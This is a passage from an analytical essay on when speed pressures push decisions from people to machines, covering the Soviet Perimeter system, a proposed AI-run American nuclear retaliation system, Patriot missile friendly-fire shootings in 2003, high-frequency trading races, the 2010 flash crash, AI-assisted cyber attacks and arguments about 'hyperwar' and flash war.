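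American presidents dealt with the danger of their own deaths mainly by delegating authority to people rather than machines. According to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of their study, presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances. Eisenhower's instructions covered emergencies in which commanders had no time or no way to reach the president. In Britain, the prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each missile submarine, who opens it only if an attack seems to have destroyed the government.

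Each of these arrangements deals with the third hurdle but creates its own danger. A commander with advance authority might misjudge the situation or act without good reason. A machine will follow its instructions even when they make no sense in the circumstances.

### A reason to wait

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile officer who had worked on Perimeter, argued after the Cold War that the system may have made Soviet leaders less likely to launch in haste. Leaders who knew that retaliation would follow even if they died could switch the system on when an alarm sounded and wait to see whether any warheads exploded.

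Suppose a leader thinks that starting a nuclear war by mistake would be exactly as bad as failing to answer a real attack. Let q be the chance that an alarm is real, and r the chance that the country could still retaliate after waiting. Launching is a mistake if the alarm is false, which has a probability of 1 − q. Waiting is a mistake if the alarm is real and retaliation then fails, which has a probability of q(1 − r). Waiting is therefore better as long as

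q < 1 / (2 − r).

If r is 20 per cent, the leader should launch once at least 56 per cent sure that the attack is real. If Perimeter raises r to 90 per cent, that threshold rises to 91 per cent.

On this account, reciprocal fear leads to delegation, which can then reduce that fear. Soviet leaders wanted Perimeter because they feared a first strike that would kill them, and having it gave them less reason to strike first. It could also have reduced the American incentive to attack, since killing the leaders would no longer prevent retaliation. But for that, the Americans had to know about the system, and the Soviet Union kept it secret.

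Perimeter's secrecy makes it look badly designed as a deterrent, but it fits Yarynich's explanation, because a secret system can still reassure its owners. The secrecy is only weak evidence for that explanation, since the Soviet Union kept most things about its nuclear forces secret.

There is evidence that Soviet leaders would have welcomed a reason to wait. During a 1972 command exercise, Leonid Brezhnev heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. When his officers asked him to press a button, he "trembled" and asked the defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise, according to a general's recollection in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). A note published by the Russian Nuclear Forces Project describes retaliation after absorbing an attack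 as the primary Soviet option, partly because it left more time to decide.

Surikov, however, told Hines that the basic Soviet plan was to strike first in a crisis, because well-informed leaders did not trust their forces to survive an attack and respond. They doubted the missiles and launchers as well as the communications, and Perimeter could help only with communications. If there were only a 30 per cent chance that enough missiles would survive, r could not be higher than 30 per cent, and the leader in the example would still launch once 59 per cent sure. The Carnegie Endowment adds that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever said it would rely mostly on retaliating after an attack.

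Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* reports a 2018 interview with Yesin that also raises a problem for Yarynich's argument. Yesin praised the modernised Perimeter, but he also said that if the United States put missiles in Europe, Russia would have no choice but to adopt a policy of pre-emptive attack. As a retired general, he does not set policy, but he evidently did not think that an improved Perimeter would let Russia wait to be attacked before striking.

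The argument is therefore sound for a country whose weapons would survive, and Soviet mobile missiles and submarines partly met that requirement. We have no direct evidence that Perimeter ever made a Soviet leader more patient.

### What could set it off by mistake

None of the well-known false alarms could have triggered Perimeter by itself, because the system required signs of nuclear explosions, such as ground tremors and radiation. The reflections that caused the 1983 satellite alarm handled by Petrov produced neither, nor did the Norwegian rocket of 1995. Explosions are much harder to mistake than satellite detections or warnings on a computer screen.

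The system could still have gone wrong if several things failed together. Suppose that during a crisis there is a 1 per cent chance of a false report of explosions and a 1 per cent chance of losing contact with the leaders. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. But if one event could cause both, the combined chance could be close to 1 in 100. Heavy conventional bombing around Moscow, for example, might set off the sensors and cut the cables. Light and radiation sensors would help to distinguish this from a nuclear attack, since conventional bombs produce no radiation. A single nuclear explosion, perhaps an accident with one of the country's own weapons, would be harder to distinguish from an attack.

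Leaders might also switch the system on too readily. Doing so is a much smaller step than launching, so they might do it early in a crisis and leave the system on for weeks. Schelling's warning model has a similar problem, in which each side is tempted to use a precaution more when it has fewer drawbacks.

The officers were the last protection against these errors, and Surikov's design would have removed that protection. According to War on the Rocks, automated systems in general often lack the understanding of context that Petrov used. The officers in the globe would have had less information than Petrov, but they might have known that a conventional war was under way, or that there had been no political crisis.

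### An American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin proposed a system for the United States that would have to work much faster. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving the president too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and give the order. They cited a RAND engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound or more, might hit its target six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive with no warning.

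They considered three ways out before turning to AI. The United States could

- build forces better able to survive a first strike, for instance by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways,
- improve its intelligence and strike first when an attack seemed imminent, or
- put its own missiles close to its rivals, so that they would face the same shortage of time and might agree to arms control.

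Lowther and McGiffin's fourth option was an AI system that would carry out decisions the president had made in advance. It would detect an attack, choose from a list of approved responses and direct the forces. They acknowledged that, unlike Perimeter, it would assess the incoming threat for itself. They also admitted that AI fails often and that nobody can train it on repeated nuclear wars the way programmers trained a champion Go program on repeated games. They said choosing among the four options was not their main concern, though they have since renewed their call for an American dead hand.

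In *Strangelove redux*, a report for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Field (2019) summed up the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. This is blunt but mostly fair, because although the president would choose the responses, the machine would decide whether an attack was happening. That judgement went wrong in the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983.

The table compares the proposal with the older systems.

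| System | What leads to a launch | Who can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter, as Hoffman describes it | Leaders' permission, nuclear explosions and lost communications | Officers in the bunker |
| Surikov's rejected design | Sensors detect an attack when leaders are dead or cut off | Nobody |
| US command rockets | An order from someone with authority | Missile and bomber crews |
| Lowther and McGiffin's proposal | AI detects an incoming attack and picks an approved response | Perhaps the launch crews, but the proposal doesn't specify |

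In *Whither Skynet?*, Luke O'Brien (2019), an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, argued that warning time had not shrunk much. He said that Russia's Avangard glider can manoeuvre, but over long distances it is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile and so gives leaders more time. Russia's Poseidon nuclear torpedo could devastate a port but could not reach a command centre in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a serious threat, but the Soviet Union could have used dozens of submarines this way during the Cold War. He thought Russia had built the new weapons mainly to get past American missile defences.

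O'Brien also doubted that a machine would make good decisions with the information available in a nuclear crisis. Both players in Go can see every stone, but in a war the enemy will feed false data to some sensors and destroy others, and a system that struggles with ambiguous data would have to interpret the gaps. He did want AI to help intelligence analysts. In 1962 American intelligence photographed the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba, but analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis.

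O'Brien is persuasive about most of the weapons. Missiles launched close to Washington are the strongest evidence that warning times are getting shorter, but they do not justify a faster decision. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers about 600 kilometres in six minutes, which is enough to reach Washington from the Atlantic but not to reach the Minuteman silos from any sea. The immediate danger is therefore to the president and the command system, the problem Perimeter addressed. Surviving forces would not have to retaliate within six minutes. If the sensors miss a stealthy missile, an AI system that depends on them will miss it too.

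So the leadership is exposed, but human delay would not cause defeat. The fourth condition, that only delegation would relieve the pressure, is not met even on Lowther and McGiffin's own account, since their first option would let the United States absorb an attack and then decide. They objected that this would cost a great deal and mean accepting the deaths of many Americans. But an automatic launch would not save those people either, because it would not stop the missiles already on their way. O'Brien suggested cheaper measures, including mobile command posts, letters for submarine commanders like the British ones, and mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft, which would give the president extra hours to decide.

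### Throwing away the steering wheel

A government might also automate its weapons to make its threats believable, a motive that has little to do with speed. Schelling saw that a threat can be hard to believe when carrying it out would be disastrous for the side that makes it. In the game of chicken, a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, because the other driver then knows that the first can no longer swerve.

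Nuclear threats are often hard to believe. A country that has just suffered a nuclear attack might well retaliate, so a threat to do so is fairly believable. But a threat to use nuclear weapons to keep conquered territory is much less believable, because the other side could respond in kind. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that nuclear threats work for anything beyond self-defence.

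Schelling's usual remedy was to raise the risk of disaster without choosing disaster. A climber roped to another can't credibly threaten to jump, but he can move closer to the edge. A machine would go further, because it could carry out a threat that a leader would abandon at the last moment. Dan Reiter writes that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) treat Perimeter as a defensive system because its purpose was to guarantee retaliation, but they warn that a country could use automation for conquest instead. In that case, the leader wants to remove human control because a person might reconsider, and human slowness is irrelevant.

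### Three surveys in Britain

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with two samples of the British public and one of Members of Parliament. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and President Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon against Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. The researchers chose Russia partly because it has made no public pledge to keep nuclear weapons under human control.

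In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the NATO action. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order, and in the automated version they also confirmed that the system was on.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
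|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Threats compared | Between groups | Between groups | Each MP saw both |
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO acts | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% for both |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower with automation | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation |
| Expected risk of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

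In the first survey, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read about Putin's own threat. The second survey left out a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but automation no longer had a statistically significant effect on their willingness to defy the threat.

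Oddly, MPs thought nuclear use was equally likely under both threats but were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the machine, which nobody can bargain with, or may have found backing down from an automated threat easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are possible, but the difference amounts to only ten or eleven of the 117 MPs, and the survey did not test their reasons.

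Making the threat explicit also mattered. The first survey began with a vague warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons, and 35 per cent of people thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied him. After an explicit threat of either kind, that share rose to 56 per cent, and support for using missiles and aircraft fell from 54 to 45 per cent, as Schwartz and Horowitz reported in the earlier version. A leader could therefore get some of the benefit just by making a clearer threat.

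The surveys also left out the large practical difficulty of proving that retaliation is automatic. A driver can see a rival's steering wheel fly out of the window, but a government cannot easily see whether its rival has switched on a computer or kept a hidden way to override it. Schwartz and Horowitz think that even an uncertain claim could frighten an opponent, but they left testing this to future research. Their results are reasonable evidence that automation could make a nuclear threat somewhat more effective if the target were sure the automation was real.

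The increased fear of accidents could help a government that makes such a threat, since a frightened opponent may give way, but it could also make the opponent attack. In Schelling's first game, with a surprise attack worth 0.9, a rise of 13 points like the one in the first survey would by itself pass the 10 per cent threshold for war. The British respondents could only choose whether to support fighting for Estonia, but a government that feared the machine could also strike first if it thought a strike could destroy Russia's weapons.

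## Missile defence, stock trading and cyber defence

Nuclear rivals had good reason to fear a first strike, but they usually had other ways of dealing with it besides deciding faster. Missile defence and stock trading don't depend on the fear Schelling described, yet people can still be far too slow for them. A sailor may have only seconds to stop a missile, and a trader may be competing with computers.

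### Guns that fire by themselves

A missile flying just above the waves may stay below a ship's horizon until it is about 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, it reaches the ship in 83 seconds, and at three times that speed it takes 28. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that serves as a warship's last defence, can hit missiles only within roughly 1.5 kilometres. The slower missile covers that distance in five seconds and the faster one in less than two, which is too little time for a sailor to find the target, aim and fire.

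The Phalanx can therefore do all of this by itself. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists two larger American systems that can also select and attack targets under conditions people define beforehand. Aegis controls a warship's longer-range missiles, and the Army uses Patriot on land against aircraft and missiles.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked with the Patriot missile defence system on and off for more than 35 years, describes how it divides work between computer and crew. The system has two modes, and in both the computer tracks and classifies objects. In semi-automatic mode, the battery cannot fire until an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, though the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

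Patriot's engineers took its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system the United States built in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where there are many other aircraft and mistakes are easier to make. The Army initially told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud missiles left operators too little time to handle each step themselves.

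Hawley criticizes how the Army used the automatic mode, but he thinks it is clearly necessary against a large salvo. If twelve missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs ten seconds for each, six get through.

Once the automatic mode is on, the crew can do little to influence the computer, so they have to make most of their decisions earlier. Officers decide when to switch the mode on, what the computer should treat as hostile, which routes friendly aircraft should fly, and whether the launchers are ready to fire.

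### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted eight successes and one probable success. But the batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent a coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, as their rules allowed, and killed both men on board the Tornado.

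The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found many causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world and were much too broad for Iraq. The battery lacked the codes for a second, simpler identification signal. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and its crew could not see the wider picture of air traffic.

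The Army had also trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. A minute is long enough for a person to decide. This crew mainly lacked information, some of which would have arrived if they had waited.

Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before anything fired. Hawley recounts that this safeguard failed when radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Its missile flew towards the nonexistent target, switched on its own seeker and found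 a US Navy F-18.

The Defense Science Board noted that enemy missiles were rare compared with friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. If Patriots had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, they would have had four false targets in addition to the nine real ones. The board thought that largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not this war, and it recommended more control by operators. An Army briefing obtained by Government Executive (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003) went further, advising crews to run the system manually and set aside safe areas for friendly aircraft.

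More operator control helps only if the operators can use it. An Army general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can do this reliably. He had warned the Army about these problems in 1992. He argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the rules require human control.

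Hawley blames the shootings mainly on training and misplaced trust. *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on the distance between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software. These explanations overlap, since better training might have taught the officer what "ready" would do in automatic mode, and better software might have prompted him to confirm it. *Machine Failing* also covers the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The captain gave the order to fire himself, so human approval does not always prevent this kind of mistake.

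After a Patriot battery shot down an American F-18, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This made another friendly-fire shooting much less likely, but ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for a battery to get permission. Hawley notes that it was lucky Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles after the change.

### Does a quick defence provoke the enemy?

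A ship's gun easily meets two of the four conditions. One is exposure, because a ship that responds too late may lose its ability to respond at all. The other is that human delay is decisive, which is true in the last five seconds. Earlier on, the crew has alternatives, such as staying out of range or sinking the ship that would launch the missile. Once a missile is close, the crew can only rely on automatic defences, including decoys that launch by themselves.

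Missile defence with the Phalanx gun involves little mutual reaction. The gun can hit only what is already close to its ship, so an enemy that is not attacking loses nothing if it reacts in two seconds instead of four. In Schelling's payoffs, a good local defence reduces h, the value of a surprise attack. The enemy may respond by buying faster missiles or firing more of them at once. This can become an expensive arms race, but it gives neither side a reason to attack today rather than next month.

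This depends on the defence staying local, and someone within its reach may still shoot first, as happened in a third incident in 2003. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 south of Najaf, and the pilot disabled the battery with a radar-seeking missile before it fired. Nobody was injured. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon official, thought the pilot had done the right thing, since the pilot may have mistaken the Patriot for an Iraqi battery. The incident closely resembles Schelling's example of the householder and the burglar, because a shot seemed to be coming and the pilot could not count on surviving it.

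A missile defence that covers a whole country can also alarm an adversary, because it could threaten the adversary's second-strike capability. A government that struck first could use the defence to stop the few enemy missiles that survived. Getting past such a defence was the fifth of Wohlstetter's hurdles for a retaliatory force.

### A race measured in microseconds

High-frequency traders are firms whose computers buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. Some act as market makers, constantly offering to buy and sell a share and earning the small difference between the two prices.

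Suppose a market maker is offering a share at £10.00 when a price jump in another market shows that the share is now worth £10.05. The market maker tries to cancel the offer while other firms try to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If ten rivals are exactly as fast as the market maker, it loses the race ten times out of eleven. Traders call buying at the old price sniping, and market makers cover the cost by charging everyone slightly more.

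Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied two investments that track the same 500 large American companies, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. Over a day or an hour their prices moved together almost perfectly, but over a few thousandths of a second they hardly moved together. The brief gaps between the prices gave traders about a thousand chances a day to profit, worth around $75 million a year.

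In 2005, a typical chance to profit from a price difference between Chicago and New York lasted 97 milliseconds, or thousandths of a second. By 2011 it lasted seven, but the typical profit per trade stayed about the same. Firms' heavy spending on speed did not use up the opportunities, because each improvement only raised the speed that everyone needed. One company spent about $300 million on a nearly straight cable between the two cities. It cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links soon made it obsolete.

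Ordinary market records show only the orders that succeed, so researchers could see the winners of these races but not the losers. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange for 2015, including the failed ones. They found that

- the average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute,
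- the winner most often beat the next firm by five to ten microseconds, or millionths of a second,
- races made up about 22 per cent of trading in these shares, and
- six firms won 82 per cent of the races.

An average race was worth about £2, but the researchers estimated that races across the world's stock markets were worth around $5 billion a year in total. For investors, this works like a tax of about 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. A blink lasts about 400 milliseconds, at least 40,000 times the usual winning margin, so no person could win one of these races.

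Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge that the spread of computers also made trading much cheaper overall. Their estimate therefore measures only the cost of the race, and markets may still be better off with machines than they were without them.

### Taking away the prize

Budish and colleagues blame the race on the exchanges' rules. They propose frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price.

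Replacing continuous trading with an auction every tenth of a second would reduce the reward for speed in two ways. A ten-microsecond advantage would matter only if news arrived in the last ten microseconds before an auction, which is one ten-thousandth of the time. And if several firms tried to buy a share still offered at £10.00 after news had raised its value to £10.05, they would have to outbid each other until the price reached about £10.05. The market maker would then get a fair price, and the fastest firm would get nothing extra. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races to trade first would cut investors' cost of liquidity by 17 per cent.

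No firm can make this change alone, because a firm that stops paying for speed loses more races. An exchange or a regulator has to change the rule for everyone, just as the concert organiser in the earlier example could hold a ballot. Exchanges may be reluctant because they sell fast connections and data to the firms that race.

Batch auctions would still leave the decisions to machines, because nobody can read the news, think and place an order within a tenth of a second, or even within the full second that an earlier draft of the proposal suggested. To give people a fair chance, an exchange would need to hold its auctions minutes apart, and investors who wanted to trade at once would have to wait. Batch auctions would remove the pressure to build ever faster machines, but people would still use machines because they are cheap and convenient.

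Stock trading meets the human delay condition more completely than any military case, and firms clearly react to each other's speed. It meets the exposure condition less well, because a firm that loses a race loses only a little money and can trade again a moment later. Firms outside the leading six supplied 58 per cent of the offers that others took in races, so being slow costs a firm money but doesn't force it out of the market.

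### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises the official investigation. The market was already weak that day, and a large seller's computer program was selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. Futures contracts are agreements to trade at a later date at a price fixed now. Between 2.41 and 2.44 pm, the program and other sellers pushed the contracts' price down by about 3 per cent.

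High-frequency firms then began passing contracts among themselves. In about 15 seconds they traded more than 27,000 but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. Trading volume was high, but almost nobody was willing to buy the contracts and keep them. The programs were reacting to one another, as Schelling's two nervous men do, and a crash could result without any intent to cause one.

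The exchange's software stopped the fall by pausing trading in the contracts for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave firms time to enter, change or cancel orders, after which prices rose. The pause had to be automatic, since no official could have noticed the problem and stepped in so quickly.

Regulators soon added pauses for individual shares. Exchanges had to stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Regulators later replaced this rule with limits on how far a price could move before a pause. An advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Five seconds is ample time for a program to recalculate its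 prices but gives a person very little time to find out why they are falling.

A trading pause works because it stops every firm at once, so none loses by waiting. Writers who warn of a "flash war" between automated armies are drawing on the flash crash, but no authority can halt two armies the way an exchange can halt trading.

### Cyber defence in 2026

If an attacker can copy or destroy a company's files within ten minutes of breaking into its network, and the person on call takes half an hour to respond, only an automatic system can stop the attack in time. The attacker may also be using AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves and can try thousands of entry points without a break. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks more than it changes what attackers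 want.

The evidence from the autumn of 2026 supports the claim about speed but not the conclusion that defenders must react equally fast. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC judged on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Cheap AI models and ready-made hacking tools had made attacks faster, more persistent and less expensive. But the agency added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attackers mostly got into organisations that had neglected basic precautions, and good practice would have kept most of them out.

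A week later, on 1 December, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of leading AI models changes the risk for every organisation. Two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated network that the UK AI Security Institute had built, even though nobody had planted a weakness in it. Attackers with models like these would not have to rely on familiar weaknesses, so the reassuring part of the November judgement may not last.

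The institute ran the test without active defenders, so it is poor evidence about whether a faster response would have stopped the models. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC advised organisations to connect less equipment to the internet and to install security updates within hours. Connecting less equipment makes speed less important, because attackers have fewer connections to use. Installing updates within hours does require organisations to move faster, and a large one would probably need software to test and install them, but a person would still have time to approve the plan.

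### Quick reactions or sturdier networks

A company faces much the same choice as a country deciding between warning time and survivable forces. It can try to detect every attack and respond before any damage occurs, or it can arrange its network so that a successful attack does limited harm. Suppose it divides the network into ten separate parts and keeps a daily copy of its files on equipment with no outside connection. An attacker who gets into one part can damage a tenth of the company's systems, and the company loses at most a day's work on them. A half-hour delay in responding then matters much less. Copies cannot undo the theft of secrets, though, so a quick response remains more valuable for a company that mainly fears spying.

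Speed is also riskier for defenders than for attackers. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers, though they can still gain a good deal from it. An obvious difference is how much harm a mistake does. An attacker whose program fails 99 times in 100 has lost very little, but a hospital whose program wrongly shuts down patient records once in every 100 alarms may do itself more harm than the attackers would. Defenders face the same choice between false alarms and missed attacks as Schelling's radar operators.

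A sensible compromise is to automate the responses that are easy to reverse. If software disconnects one laptop by mistake, an employee loses an afternoon's work. Shutting down a hospital's records system can wait for a person, who will know whether surgeons are using it. Strategic Air Command's fail-safe procedure followed the same principle, since bombers could take off on warning but had to turn back unless they received an order to attack.

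Cyber defence therefore meets the four conditions only in some cases. An organisation with one open network and no separate copies is highly exposed, but preparation can greatly reduce that exposure. Human delay can decide the outcome when an attack takes minutes, but ordinary precautions taken weeks earlier would have stopped many of the attacks in November. Unlike a trading firm, an organisation can adopt most of these alternatives without waiting for its rivals or a regulator.

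Whether automatic cyber defence creates reciprocal fear depends on what the system does. Attackers and defenders push each other to improve, but a company that disconnects its own computers gives no one a reason to attack sooner, because it threatens nobody. Software that automatically struck back could create that fear, because attackers often work through other people's hijacked computers. A counterattack might hit a foreign hospital, and that country's government could reasonably conclude that it was under attack.

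## The argument that faster warfare needs machine decisions

A ship's gun that fires by itself does one narrow job for a few seconds, after officers decide to switch it on. For about 25 years, some American officers and officials have argued that the rest of war will also become too fast for people to keep up, so machines will end up choosing most targets and directing most units.

### From radar screens to "hyperwar"

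Thomas Adams, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, made an early version of the argument in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001). He argued that war had begun to move beyond the human senses when radar let crews fire at images on a screen, and that weapons then in development would be too fast, small and numerous for people to direct. He did not welcome this. He wrote that robotic weapons were leading in a direction that people might not like but "probably are unable to avoid" (quoted in Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots*, 2018).

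Robert Work made the argument part of Pentagon planning. *20YY* (2014), a report he wrote with Shawn Brimley shortly before he became deputy defense secretary, predicted that the United States "will be driven to these systems". In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), he pointed to eastern Ukraine, where commanders said that artillery hit them within minutes after they switched on a radio.

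Work's best examples were defensive. One was Israel's Iron Dome, which lets incoming rockets fall if it calculates that they will land on empty ground. Another was electronic warfare. When an American jamming aircraft picked up an unfamiliar signal, the crew used to bring the data home for specialists, who might later produce a response. Work expected learning software to find a response during the mission. But he also said that only people should decide when to use lethal force.

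Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, recalled on the 80,000 Hours podcast that Work had asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that decide faster but badly. Scharre said some Chinese scholars call the point at which combat outruns human control a "battlefield singularity".

The American word for much the same idea is "hyperwar". John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, who ran an AI company, described it in a 2017 article. According to C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017), they imagined swarms of weapons fighting in the air, at sea and in computer networks without waiting for human decisions. They defined the change as "the minimization of human decision-making in the vast majority of processes" that war has traditionally required.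 In *AI Will Change War* (2021), they also called for AI that was safer and easier to explain.

The US National Security Commission on AI, which the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, concluded more narrowly in its 2021 final report that people would be unable to defend against AI-enabled cyberattacks, drone swarms and missile attacks without help from AI. Schmidt and the retired general Mark Milley have since argued that AI could also speed up planning. In a passage that Computer Weekly quotes, they imagine software simulating different approaches to a battle thousands of times before it begins.

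In 2026 the Pentagon's language became more urgent. ARI quotes the Secretary of War calling for AI adoption at "wartime speed". The phrase refers to how quickly the military acquires AI, which it could then use for routine tasks such as ordering spare parts. The argument for machine decisions in combat needs a further claim, stated in The Cipher Brief, that a human review step can be "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage" if a rival removes people from its decisions altogether.

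### Six premises

In 2016 Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, described an Israeli experiment in which a tank detected incoming fire, turned its turret and aimed at the source, then waited for a person to pull the trigger. "It would take nothing to automate firing back," he said, according to Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016). He expected other countries to automate it and thought the United States would be at a fundamental disadvantage if it did not.

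For this to become an argument about war in general, six things have to be true.

| Premise | Is it Schelling's? |
|---|---|
| A side that responds too late loses the means to respond | Yes |
| Each side speeds up because it expects the other to | Yes |
| Machines can make the necessary decisions faster than people | No |
| The time they save decides who wins | No |
| Their decisions are good enough that mistakes do not cancel the gain | No |
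| Nothing else would make a slower side safe | No, and his own remedies count against it |

Kendall's tank example holds up well under this test, because a tank that fires second may not get to fire at all, and a gunner is slower than a computer. But an army that loses ten tanks in the first minute can still fight with the other five hundred. Similarly, if the American nuclear force had lost its missile silos, it would still have had its submarines.

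Quillette's article adds an argument about numbers. A person can approve every shot only if the enemy doesn't present too many targets at once, and nobody expects future enemies to hold back. Suppose 500 drones arrive over two minutes and each approval takes five seconds. One operator can handle 24 of them, so the defenders need 21 operators, which is expensive but possible. If the defenders have only two seconds to respond to each drone, no number of operators is enough, because each approval still takes five. More staff can therefore solve a problem of volume but not a problem of reaction time, and writers on hyperwar often treat the two as the same.

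Common Dreams' *Robot Generals* (2020), a critical account, shows how two arguments for machine command become mixed up. It describes American strategists as arguing for it partly because sensors produce too much information and partly because battles that once lasted weeks might take hours or minutes. Software could sort the information and still leave the decision to a person.

### Flash war

Scharre worries mostly that automated forces could set each other off before anyone could intervene. He calls this a flash war, by analogy with the 2010 flash crash in share prices.

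Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait with uncrewed boats. One navy programs its boats to shadow any intruder at 500 metres and, if fired on, to attack both the boat that fired and the coastal radar that guided it. The other programs its boats to fire on anything that stays within a kilometre for ten seconds. Each navy thinks its own rules are reasonable, but neither has seen the other's. A minute or two after the boats meet, the first navy's boats have fired on the other country's territory.

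As with Schelling's two nervous men, whether such an exchange grows depends on how strongly each side responds to the other. If each response is 20 per cent stronger than the action it answers, the tenth is about six times as strong as the action that started the exchange. If each is 20 per cent weaker, the tenth is only about a tenth as strong. Speed alone does not make the exchange grow, because the arithmetic is the same whether a response takes a second or an hour. But faster responses leave leaders less time to notice the problem and change the rules. Ten responses take ten hours at one an hour, but only ten seconds at one a second.

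Scharre doesn't know how anyone would limit the speed of a war, which has no equivalent of a trading pause. He also thinks automation would have made the Cuban missile crisis more brittle. A commander can tell an officer to use force in self-defence, "but don't start a war", and trust the officer to work out what that means.

Language models now handle vague instructions much better than older automation could, so the objection that machines handle them poorly is weaker than it was. A harder objection to answer, from Scharre, is that a military can test its own system thoroughly but cannot know how that system will interact with an enemy system it has never encountered.

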